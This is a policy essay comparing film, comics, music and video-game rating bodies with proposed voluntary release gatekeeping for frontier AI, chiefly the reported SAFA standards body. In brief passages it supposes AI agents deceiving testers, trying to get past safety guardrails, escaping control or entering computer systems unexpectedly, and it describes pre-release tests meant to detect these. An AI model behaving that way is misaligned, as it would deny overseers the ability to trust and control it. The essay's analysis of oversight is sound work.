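# What Industry Content-Rating Bodies Reveal About Voluntary AI Release Gatekeeping

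## What rating bodies are and what the AI companies propose

A rating body is an organisation, usually funded by an industry, that judges products before release and gives each one a seal or an age rating. Hollywood has had one since the 1930s. American comic book publishers, record companies and video game makers later built their own systems. No statute required these systems. Companies created them mostly when politicians or campaigners were threatening harsher measures, and the people who ran the stricter ones had a large say in what Americans could watch at a cinema or buy at a newsstand.

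In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a private body for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The entertainment industry has about ninety years of experience with similar arrangements, some of it bad, which makes it a reasonable guide to how an AI version might turn out. The comparison is weaker on risk, because AI models could cause harm that entertainment can't, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. But the organisational problem is similar, because in both cases competing firms pay for a body to judge their own products and then have to accept its decisions or find a way round them.

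### Five systems in entertainment

The Production Code was the American film industry's set of rules on content. The studios' trade association, now called the Motion Picture Association (MPA), adopted it in 1930. The rules had little force until 1934, when the association opened an office that could grant or withhold a seal. The big studios, which also owned many of the best cinemas, agreed not to show a film without one. The Code lasted until 1968.

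Comic book publishers adopted a similar arrangement in 1954. Their trade association, the Comics Magazine Association of America, wrote the Comics Code and hired reviewers to check each comic before printing. Approved issues carried a stamp on the cover, and many wholesalers would not handle comics without it. The Code weakened over the decades, and the last big publishers dropped it in 2011.

The Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) replaced the Production Code in 1968 and still rates films in the United States. It is a division of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which set it up with the cinema owners' trade association. Under the MPA's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), every rater must be a parent, and the fees that producers and distributors pay to submit films fund the rating board. The five ratings run from G, for all ages, to NC-17, which admits nobody aged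 17 or under.

The music industry's Parental Advisory label is the loosest of the five. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents the record companies, agreed to warnings on explicit albums in 1985 and introduced a standard label in 1990. Each company decides which of its own releases need the label, and no board listens to the records, so the system hardly has a rating body.

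The video game industry's trade association founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994. The ESRB is a non-profit organisation and says its main task is to help consumers, especially parents, choose games. Its ratings have three parts: an age category, short descriptors of the content behind that category, and notices about features such as in-game purchases or contact with other players.

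### Seals and labels

The Production Code and the Comics Code were seal systems, in which a product had to stay off the market unless a reviewer approved it. The film ratings since 1968, the Parental Advisory label and the game ratings are label systems, in which every product may go on sale but carries an age rating or a warning. The reviewer chooses the category, and buyers decide whether to buy the product.

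Under CARA's rules, raters do not determine what filmmakers may put in a film, and the association states that even G, the mildest rating, is not a "certificate of approval". CARA will rate any film, before or after release, and its harshest rating, NC-17, still lets adults buy a ticket. It has no category for refusal, which was the Production Code's entire means of enforcement.

The one real obligation in the same rules is that members of the MPA must submit every film they mean to show in American cinemas, and may show it only with a rating. Other producers can decline the rating, or hand it back, and release the film unrated. A big studio therefore has to let CARA judge its film, but the film cannot fail, so the obligation is not a seal. Much of what the AI proposals call "testing before release" likewise involves a requirement to submit a model, but no requirement that it pass.

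An age rating works by informing the person who will bear the consequences, or that person's parents. The ESRB cites a 2025 survey by Hart Research Associates in which 83% of parents whose children play video games knew of the ratings and 77% regularly checked them before buying. Those are the right things to measure for a label system, since a label that nobody reads does nothing. Suppose a rating body put a warning on an AI model because it was unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The people at risk would be the networks' owners, who are not buying the model and have no reason to read its label. A criminal who did read it would learn which model to use. For harms that fall on outsiders, only the developer's decision about whether, and to whom, to release the model protects anyone.

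Labels can still be useful for AI risks that fall on the customer. A firm choosing an AI agent to manage its files would like to know how often the agent deletes the wrong ones, and a published grade would help it about as much as an age rating helps a parent. But the AI companies' proposals concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over the models, which almost by definition endanger people other than the customer.

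So a body that decides whether an AI model may be released is a seal system, and its closest precedents are the two older codes. Its supporters therefore can't easily rely on the ESRB's reputation. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, told Congress in 2009 that the ESRB had "the strongest self-regulatory code", a line the ESRB still quotes. But the FTC was praising a body that sorts games into age bands and markets them honestly. The ESRB has never had to tell a large publisher that it must not release a finished game. The record of the Production Code office and the Comics Code's reviewers is less flattering but more relevant, because they did have to block releases by studios and publishers.

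A labelling system can work like one that bars release if sellers refuse to stock anything with a harsh label, as many cinemas did with NC-17 films. The MPA states in its rules that an NC-17 is not a negative judgement on a film, but cinemas could still refuse to show it. Similarly, a body that only published grades could keep an AI model off the market if cloud providers and large corporate customers refused anything below a certain grade. Whether they would refuse depends on how models are distributed as well as on the label.

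### The proposal of July 2026

The AI companies' plan goes back to *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. He proposed that the United States set up a "Standards Body" for the most capable models, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices US brokers under a federal agency's supervision. Industry would supply most of the funding, which would have to be large because expert staff and the computing power for large-scale tests are expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

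The body would decide which models it covers by choosing a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Models that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of their country of origin or whether the developer published them or kept them closed. Models below the thresholds, such as a typical one from a start-up or a university, would be exempt. Developers of frontier models would be encouraged to follow good practices, including publishing technical details of each model, securing their networks and vetting key personnel.

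At first, the developers would voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", in Hassabis's words, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

The first stage resembles the private advice that a film producer might seek before finishing a cut. It is not a seal, because Hassabis attaches no consequence to a bad result, and it is hardly a label, because he does not propose that the body publish its findings. The second stage is fully a seal system. Since it would cover every frontier model sold in the country, it would presumably need a law behind it, which neither of the old codes had.

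Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests had proved effective, although that decision would move the scheme from its voluntary stage to its mandatory one. He also sets no minimum for the "up to" 30 days, so a developer that handed over its model the day before launch would still be taking part. These gaps may only reflect the shortness of the essay, but a company that disliked the second stage could use them to delay it for years.

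Hassabis is more specific about the tests. They would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk fields, and the body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories where national security was involved. Tests of AI agents could look for signs of deception and attempts to get past safety guardrails. The body would revise the tests often, perhaps quarterly at first, and drop any that had become too easy. Early on, it would write them in consultation with the companies whose models it was testing. Later it should have the staff to write its own and keep them hidden, so that developers could not tune their models to them. The body would also work with developers on serious weaknesses discovered after release and, if the situation became serious enough, coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier companies. None of the five entertainment systems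 had a power comparable to coordinating a slowdown. The Production Code office could hold up individual films but was not expected to slow film production in general.

In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said the board should have an independent majority and include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source world. He hoped the body could be operating before the end of 2026. He also expected companies to like the "frontier" designation, since only important models would need testing. Film studios were never proud of having to submit scripts, but an AI company trying to impress investors may well welcome the designation.

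The other leading proposal would have the government certify models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported two days later that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power to block a model's release from its first day. Both men therefore ultimately wanted some form of certification, but they differed over who should control it and how soon it should become binding.

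A seal for AI could limit a model to certain users, much as an R or NC-17 rating limits who can see a film. Axios reported that OpenAI had agreed to a similar limit for its GPT-5.6 model, which went at launch only to partners the government had vetted and was released to the public only after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. Such a limit is easier to enforce than a cinema's age restriction as long as customers reach the model through the developer's own servers. The developer can't enforce it on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

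### SAFA, as reported and as confirmed

The three companies already had a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, gave it the job of advancing safety research, technical evaluations and shared best practice, but set up no approval process. In September 2026 the companies began to discuss something that could hold them to a standard.

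OpenAI went on the record first, on 9 September, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". He added that such standards would complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. On 12 September, Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, but the three companies had already been talking before that, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. CNN's sources described the same talks to Gold (2026) in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Gold adds that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

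On 15 September, OpenAI officially confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body derived from Hassabis's proposal (AFP dispatch in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). That confirmation and Lehane's statement are the reliable evidence. They establish that the project exists, but very little about its design.

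Nearly everything else comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. According to the main account, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September), the companies are going ahead without government oversight and hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had first wanted federal supervision, but that became unavailable when a draft White House order failed to win enough support. The technology news site TNW relayed the story, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that TNW had not independently verified it and that nobody had set out the body's enforcement powers.

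A longer summary of the same reporting appeared on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It attributes four planned functions to SAFA:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's deployment;
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments that they have already made;
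- accrediting independent auditors and audit firms.

The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of that work. Some members of the group thought the center lacked the resources and wanted to add tests of their own, but they had not agreed on how to divide the work. The membership rules were also unsettled. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment, as in Hassabis's essay, but the planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or most open-source developers. Those developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

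According to 李, the people under discussion for the top posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, the founder of the AI testing organisation METR, was among the possible scientific advisers. Some of the people on the list had not yet been approached, so it is better evidence of the kind of standing the companies want than of who will serve.

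None of the four functions includes the power to stop a release. Taken at face value, the SAFA of the September reports is a body that writes standards and certifies the people who check them, not a seal or label system. That is less than Hassabis asked for in his second stage and much less than the Production Code office had in 1934. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for roughly this reason, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new institution. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The two complaints are in tension, since a body too weak to hold back its founders' models would have trouble shutting out a rival's. It might still do so if customers began requiring suppliers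 to meet its standards.

The history of seals is still relevant to SAFA. A common standard for tests before deployment and accredited auditors to apply it are most of what a seal system needs. The missing part is an agreement about what happens to a model that fails. The companies could add one quickly. The film industry did something similar when it used a seal to enforce rules that had been on paper for four years.

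As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive for SAFA, and the detailed accounts of it all date from September. The lack of news is weak evidence about the plan's progress, because the target of early 2027 has not passed. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He wrote that whether people keep control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

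The existing dated commitments come from a separate voluntary accord, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed with the White House in late September. SAFA's planners, by contrast, expected to leave Meta out at first. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of 4 December in the Jerusalem Post, gives the terms that the White House announced after meeting with the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and to announce how it will put in place controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then.

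The government has published these dates, so they are official, unlike SAFA's timetable, but the commitments are modest. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company hires its own auditor, whereas a single rating body would judge them all, and none of the dated commitments gives the auditor a say in whether a model is released. SAFA might eventually accredit the auditors the accord calls for, which would link the two schemes, but this is a guess because the September accounts of SAFA came out just before the companies signed the accord.

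## Why industries set up their own gatekeepers

The SAFA plan and the White House accord both came after months of argument in Washington about regulating AI. Entertainment companies set up their own systems in similar circumstances. Each time, a government or a pressure group threatened something the companies expected to be worse, and once the threat was specific, the companies usually had some sort of system running within a year. These systems mostly held off new laws but did little to remove existing ones.

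### Film censors and the Catholic boycott

Much of the United States censored films before Hollywood had any rules of its own. *Not Yet Rated* (Piepenburg, 2018) traces the practice to Chicago, which in 1907 gave its police chief the power to review films before the public saw them. Cinema operators sued and lost. They argued in part that the ordinance gave the chief no standards to apply, but the court thought anyone of "healthy and wholesome mind" would know what "immoral" meant. By the early 1920s Pennsylvania, Ohio, Kansas, Maryland and New York had state boards, and many cities had their own. Distributors paid for the reviews. The Supreme Court had upheld Ohio's board in 1915, so the studios could not expect much help from judges.

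The studios founded their trade association in 1922, mainly to fight the censors, and hired a former postmaster general, Will Hays, to run it. In 1927 Hays and six other men agreed on a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls", based on what censors usually cut. Hays hoped to "forestall the demand for further censorship" and eventually to get the existing censorship laws repealed. Producers mostly ignored the list, and some returned it unopened. In 1929 producers sent the association only 21% of their scripts for review.

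By the end of that year the threat had grown. As Piepenburg recounts, censors were ordering a record number of cuts, President Hoover was considering antitrust action against the studios, and legislators had introduced censorship bills in Congress and in the states. The association adopted the Production Code in early 1930 but enforced it loosely until 1934, when a Catholic organisation, the Legion of Decency, began a boycott of films that broke the Code. A boycott can hurt a business much sooner than a law can, and this one came during the Depression. Within months Hays had put a prominent Catholic, Joseph Breen, in charge of a new enforcement office. Members who broke the Code faced a $25,000 fine, although the association's lawyers later advised dropping it because it might violate antitrust law.

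The industry took about four years to make its written rules effective, and it did so under pressure from customers more than from legislators. Hays had wanted to prevent federal censorship and end state and city censorship. Congress never created a federal film censor, but the state and city boards continued for three more decades, until the Supreme Court's 1965 decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* made most of their statutes unenforceable.

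### Comics, film ratings, lyrics and games

Comic book publishers wrote the Comics Code in 1954, after an earlier code had failed. Some publishers had adopted the earlier one in 1948, when dozens of cities were restricting the sale of crime comics, but most of the big companies stayed out or soon left. In April 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comics for juvenile crime, and a Senate subcommittee on delinquency opened hearings in New York. The publishers had a new association by September and a new code by October. In its 1955 report, the subcommittee rejected federal censorship and left the matter to the industry, but warned that Congress would find other means if the industry failed. Some states, including New York, passed laws on comics anyway.

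The film ratings of 1968 were a response to a new kind of local law. After *Freedman*, cities that could no longer easily ban films began to classify them by age. In spring 1968 the Supreme Court struck down Dallas's classification ordinance as too vague, but Piepenburg notes that the Court did not object to a city having a classification board, so cities could try again with clearer wording. Jack Valenti, who ran the film association, believed that as many as forty local boards were ready to start, and Senator Margaret Chase Smith was pressing for a national system. The association had its own ratings by that autumn. Dallas redrafted its ordinance and kept its board until 1993, but local boards never formed in the numbers Valenti feared.

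The record companies faced the weakest threat of the four industries. In 1985 the Parents Music Resource Center, a group founded by the wives of several Washington politicians, campaigned for warnings on albums. A Senate committee held a hearing that September, but its chairman said it was not promoting any legislation. About six weeks later, the record companies agreed to use warnings. Frank Zappa, who testified against the idea, accused them of trading away musicians' rights to get Congress to pass a levy on blank tapes. If he was right, the companies were seeking a favour from Congress as much as avoiding a punishment. The 1985 agreement let each company word its own warning. The standard label came only in 1990, when legislators in about twenty states were proposing compulsory labels. Most of the sponsors then withdrew their bills. Louisiana's legislature passed one, but the governor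 vetoed it.

The video game industry set up its own rating system under threat of legislation. Senator Joseph Lieberman held a hearing on violent games in December 1993 and introduced a bill in February 1994 to create a federal commission on game ratings. At a second hearing in March, the industry promised a system of its own. Harris (2019), in *Part 3* of an oral history commissioned by the ESRB, gathers the recollections of people who had to build it, most of whom were proud of the result. Sega already had a rating system, but Nintendo would not adopt anything its main rival had created. Valenti's association offered to rate games itself. The game companies declined, partly because, as one of their negotiators put it, Valenti reported to the heads of film studios that competed with games for people's time. They founded a trade association in April, the ESRB was rating games by September,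 and Lieberman stopped pursuing his bill.

These cases are a biased sample, so they may overstate how dependably self-regulation heads off a law. An industry that faced a threat, did nothing and escaped would leave no rating body to study. Some of the bills might also have failed anyway, since Congress has considered many bills about offensive entertainment and passed very few.

### The economics of acting first

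Economists have a fairly simple account of why companies behave this way. Stricter rules cost an industry more, in lost sales and in the expense of running the system, but they also make legislators less likely to act. The industry picks the level of strictness that makes the following sum as small as possible:

total expected cost = cost of the code + (chance of regulation × cost of regulation)

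Suppose, purely as an illustration, that regulation would cost an industry 100, in whatever unit is convenient, and that it has three options.

| Option | Cost of the code | Chance of regulation | Expected cost of regulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 0 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Modest code | 15 | 20% | 20 | 35 |
| Strict code | 40 | 5% | 5 | 45 |

The industry will choose the modest code, because a strict one would cost 25 more and save only 15 by reducing the risk further. If the political mood changes and the chance of regulation without a code falls to 10%, doing nothing costs 10. That is less than the modest code itself costs, before counting any remaining risk. The industry will then do nothing, even if the code would have removed the threat completely.

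Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, developed a version in which the public poses the threat. Organising and lobbying are expensive for ordinary people. If companies voluntarily improve enough, a law would add too little to justify a campaign, and the companies avoid the stricter rules that a campaign would have won. They tested this on toxic chemical releases in the United States and found larger reductions where more people belonged to conservation groups, their measure of the threat. In some conditions the public is also better off, since it gets part of the improvement without paying for a campaign.

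*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) is less encouraging. It models an industry body that investigates its own members for fraud and finds that the body would investigate less often than customers would want. The threat of government enforcement makes the body stricter, but only enough to keep the government out. One of the paper's examples is the National Association of Securities Dealers, which later became part of FINRA, the model for both Hassabis's proposal and SAFA.

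The entertainment record fits this account reasonably well. Hays's 1927 list was optional while the threat was diffuse, and the association added fines and a seal when it faced a boycott. Record companies made their warnings uniform only when the state bills appeared. The comics publishers fit less well, because their code was harsher than anything the Senate had asked for. It banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles and ended a whole genre. Fear probably explains some of this harshness, although publishers who sold no horror comics gave up very little by banning them.

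The formula also treats an industry as one company making one decision. In practice, every firm benefits from avoiding a law, including those that did nothing to avoid it. Suppose twenty equal firms share the costs in the example, so regulation would cost each firm 5 and the modest code costs each 0.75. A firm that quits the code saves 0.75. Its departure might raise the chance of regulation by two percentage points, but that adds only 0.1 to its own expected cost, and the other nineteen firms bear the rest. Every firm can do the same calculation, and if they all quit, each has an expected cost of 3 instead of 1.75.

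The comics code of 1948 failed in roughly this way. The game industry had the same problem on a smaller scale. Dona Fraser, who worked for the publisher Acclaim, told Harris that the company's first reaction was "Screw ratings!" and that it sometimes "forgot" to put the rating on the package artwork. Acclaim eventually complied because that was easier. In film and comics, most of the pressure on reluctant firms came from cinemas and wholesalers that refused to handle unapproved products.

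The problem is milder when an industry has only a few large firms. With three firms in the example, one that quit would save 5 and add about 4.4 to its own expected losses, so it would gain little by leaving. With two firms, both would stay. This may partly explain why Google, OpenAI and Anthropic got as far as they did. But Meta and the developers of open-weight models would also benefit if SAFA persuaded Congress to leave AI alone, and under the plans reported in September, its first standards would not have bound most of them.

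### Games after the legal threat receded

If a rating body depends on the threat of regulation, removing that threat should weaken it. A 2011 Supreme Court ruling came close to testing this. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Court voted seven to two to strike down a 2005 California law against selling violent video games to minors. The majority opinion gave games the same First Amendment protection as books and films. States could no longer expect to restrict violent games by law, which was much of what the industry had feared since 1993.

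The ratings system carried on as before. According to ESRB's *Our History*, shops' enforcement of the ratings was 87% in the FTC's checks in both 2011 and 2013. The ESRB also expanded its work by adding notices about interactive features, offering free ratings for downloadable games and, in 2013, helping found an international coalition that rates games and apps for many countries. The industry would have had little reason to do this if it saw ratings only as insurance against legislation.

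The test is weaker than it looks, however. Lower courts had been striking down similar laws for about a decade, so the game companies probably never thought regulation was very likely, and the ruling may not have changed their estimate much. Two of the seven justices who voted against the law objected mainly to its vagueness and might have accepted a better-drafted one. The figures also cover only shops, so they don't show whether the ESRB's raters became more lenient.

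The ratings also helped the industry win. A state that wants to restrict speech has to show a serious problem that it can't solve in a milder way. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion, said that the ESRB system "does much to ensure that minors cannot purchase seriously violent games" and concluded that the law would fill only a modest gap. If publishers had then stopped rating their games, they would have widened that gap and given the next legislature a better argument. In terms of the formula, the chance of regulation after 2011 was low partly because the code existed.

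Even allowing for this, fear of the law can't be the whole explanation. Survey figures quoted by the ESRB suggest that many parents use the ratings. A shop that sells a very violent game to a ten-year-old will get a complaint from the child's mother whether or not it has broken a law. Console makers and large retailers had built the ratings into their own rules. Foreign governments gave the industry another reason to keep the ratings. Official classification bodies in Australia and South Korea later joined the international coalition, and a publisher could satisfy several countries by filling in one questionnaire.

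The most important factor is probably that publishers give up very little by accepting a rating. A game with a Mature rating can still sell millions of copies. When following a code requires almost no sacrifice, small benefits are enough to keep it going. Studios give up far more under a seal system, because they can't make films that would be refused a seal. The Production Code lost its hold in the 1950s and 1960s, as the courts were dismantling the state censors. The studios had also been forced to give up their cinemas by then, so it is hard to say how much the fading threat of censorship contributed, but the timing is what the theory predicts.

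An AI body that published grades would put little burden on its members. One that could hold back a frontier model for several months, while competitors outside the system released theirs, would burden them heavily. The ESRB's survival after *Brown* is therefore good evidence that an AI labelling scheme could outlast the political conditions that produced it, but poor evidence about whether a body with the power to refuse a release could do the same.

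### The threat to AI companies in 2026

The AI companies fit the theory poorly because they began by asking for the government supervision that an industry code is supposed to prevent.

President Trump postponed an executive order on AI in May 2026, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China (Axios, *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). He changed course within two weeks. An order in early June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Hassabis published his proposal in mid-July. Three days later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same FINRA template, which Treasury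 Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

That plan seems to have become the draft order that failed. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cited two people who had seen a draft, which called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that produce state-of-the-art models. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, described the proposed organisation as a public-private body that would supervise model releases. After the order stalled, the three companies went ahead with SAFA on their own.

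One reason for companies to ask for a regulator is the free-rider problem. A federally backed body could bind Meta and everyone else, whereas a private one binds only its volunteers. Regulation may also cost some firms less than others. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, and that start-ups would find it much harder. A rule that costs a company 10 and its competitors 50 may be worth lobbying for. The companies' leaders may well also believe what they say about the dangers. The theory leaves this out because it assumes that a company cares about its costs and not about the harm itself.

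The companies kept planning a standards body after the draft order stalled, although the theory would predict that they lose interest, as in the example where the chance of regulation falls to 10%. Public statements from Washington gave them little reason to fear regulation. On 13 September, Trump said that "we can put guardrails" on AI but that unnamed "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). His adviser David Sacks told CBS News in an interview that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms of the late-September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

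The companies may have been influenced more by what the president's officials had been doing than by his remarks. Axios counted two occasions that summer when fears of cyberattacks pushed the administration to improvise restrictions, first on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company that has already had a launch held up has reason to want a predictable procedure, even if nobody is threatening legislation. The companies may also have wanted to start early, because a standards body takes a long time to build and one serious accident could change the politics of AI overnight.

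The threat from Congress has since grown. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that three serious bills were under consideration. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model could be released. If the theory is right, SAFA should get stricter as the bills advance, and if they fail, its launch should slip or its powers should shrink.

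SAFA may not head off legislation as well as the older systems did. The Production Code dealt with the sex and crime on screen that Catholic campaigners complained about. Political anger about AI is much broader. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News said data centres had made AI a major election-year issue, with voters in both parties worried about farmland, water and electricity bills. It also quoted Barack Obama urging Democrats to talk about children and jobs. A body that tests models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities would address none of these concerns. The Council on Foreign Relations essay also argues that the public would not accept a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear.

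### State laws and the film comparison

The states are the more persistent threat. Trump's administration has tried to stop them from regulating AI, with little success in Congress. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. The same article quotes a complaint in a draft executive order that state legislatures had introduced over 1,000 AI bills. The law firm Proskauer reported that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws by the end of the year. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would override a stronger state law.

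An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, compares conflicting state rules on chatbots to local film censorship. It argues that such rules are especially hard on small companies, which might have to run different versions of a product in different states. Film studios had the same difficulty, the essay says, and solved it with a voluntary national rating system. It says AI developers could do likewise by submitting their products to an independent evaluator for labels such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". State attorneys general would prosecute companies that faked a rating. To keep large companies from taking over, the essay suggests a council of developers, regulators, consumer groups and academics. It cites the Forest Stewardship Council, which divides its votes equally among industry, environmental and community members.

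The comparison with film ratings describes the problem fairly but makes the solution look more promising than it is. Courts had removed most of the patchwork of local film censors by 1965, and the ratings then stopped a second one from forming. The earlier attempt to use private rules against existing censors, under Hays, left the state boards in place for decades. AI companies are closer to Hays's position than to Valenti's, because several states already have AI laws in force or about to take effect, and no court has struck them down. A private body might persuade undecided states to wait, but it is unlikely to get California to repeal any of its AI laws.

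The essay also addresses a different danger from the one that worries SAFA's planners. It opens with lawsuits over teenagers who killed themselves after long use of AI companions. In those cases the user was the victim, and a parent choosing an app would have wanted to know about the risk. A chatbot rating could therefore draw the same support that kept game ratings going after *Brown*. Parents who buy games want accurate ratings, and if a publisher persuaded the ESRB to rate a brutal game as suitable for everyone, the publisher and the shops that sold it would soon have angry customers. This pressure costs the government nothing and doesn't depend on who is in the White House.

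A release decision about a dangerous model has no such constituency, because much of the harm falls on people who are not customers. If a standards body wrongly cleared a model that was very good at breaking into hospital networks, the developer's customers, who mostly wanted help writing software, would still get what they paid for, and some would get it sooner because the body was lenient. The hospitals could refuse to buy from that developer, but this would not protect them or put much pressure on the body to be stricter.

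Some outsiders have leverage over developers. Insurers could charge more to cover a developer with a poor safety record, victims could sue, and a developer whose model caused a disaster would lose even customers who were not harmed. But these pressures work mainly after the damage, and they work badly if nobody can tell which model the attacker used. Before a release, the people with the strongest interest in a strict decision are neither buying nor selling the model, and they can influence the decision mostly through politics. An AI body with the power to refuse a release would therefore depend on a continuing threat of legislation much more than the ESRB has.

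## How a product is judged before release

Rating bodies differ widely in how much of a product they see before judging it. CARA's raters watch every film in full. For boxed games, the ESRB's raters watch footage that the publisher selects. Most mobile apps get their age rating from a questionnaire, and no rater looks at the app until it is on sale. Reviewers of AI models have a harder job than all of these raters because nobody knows how to examine an entire model.

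### One film's path through CARA

To have a $20 million thriller rated, an independent producer applies online, names a contact person and pays a fee. CARA's *Film Submissions for Ratings* lists fees of $16,000 for such a film, $27,000 for a film that cost over $75 million, and $800 for a short. During production, the producer can ask CARA's filmmaker liaison how a scene in the script is likely to affect the rating. The advice is not binding, and the Motion Picture Association bars the raters from considering it.

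CARA issues a final rating only after its raters have watched the completed film. They sometimes watch an unfinished version, but the rating is then tentative. This happens often with films that depend on computer-generated effects, according to *"G" Is for Golden* (2018), the Motion Picture Association of America's own account of the system. The raters flag the scenes that might need a harsher rating once the effects are added, and look again at the final cut.

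At that time the board had eight to thirteen raters and watched two or three films a day. Ordinary raters must have a child between five and fifteen when they join, may serve for up to seven years, and can't have any other tie to the entertainment industry. The chair recruited some of them at parent-teacher meetings and hair salons. CARA names its chair and senior raters but keeps the others anonymous so that studios and campaigners can't lobby them.

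When the film ends, each rater fills in a ballot before any discussion. The senior rater announces the result and leads a discussion until the raters agree, with the chair breaking any tie. Each rater then completes a final ballot listing the content they think requires the rating. The chair or senior rater uses these ballots to write the descriptor, the short phrase that appears beside the rating, such as "intense sequences of sci-fi violence". A descriptor covers only content strong enough to earn the rating, so an R-rated film whose descriptor mentions only sex may also contain a fair amount of violence, if that violence would have been acceptable at PG-13.

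The silent first ballot is a good precaution because a rater who thought a scene was harmless may not want to say so after a forceful colleague has called it shocking.

The producer hears the result within a day or two. Suppose the thriller gets an R and the producer wanted a PG-13. The producer can accept the R and receive a certificate within 48 hours, or re-edit the film and resubmit it at no extra charge. The senior rater will explain what would have to change. CARA's chair can space out the repeat screenings, because raters who see the same stabbing three times in a week may stop noticing it. The producer can also appeal to a separate board, drawn mostly from the film industry, but few do. In 2017 CARA rated 563 films, producers appealed five of the ratings, and the board overturned one. Because this producer does not belong to the association, the producer can also withdraw the film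 and release it unrated.

After CARA has certified a rating, every copy shown in the United States must be identical to the one its raters watched.

These rules date from July 2020 and still seem to be in force, since CARA's submission page sends filmmakers who want to appeal to page 12 of the rules, where the 2020 edition covers appeals. Deseret News (2025) reported in November that the association had quietly put a much more detailed guide for parents online, after years of disclosing little about how it assessed films. CARA's *Ratings Guide*, which does not replace the rules, describes what each rating usually allows and defines dozens of descriptors, some of them finely. For instance, "strong bloody violence" is worse than "strong/bloody violence", in which much of the violence is strong or bloody but not both.

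### What most parents would think

CARA's raters are supposed to choose the rating they think most American parents would choose, even if they disagree with it themselves. The association says it wants to reflect parents' values rather than improve them.

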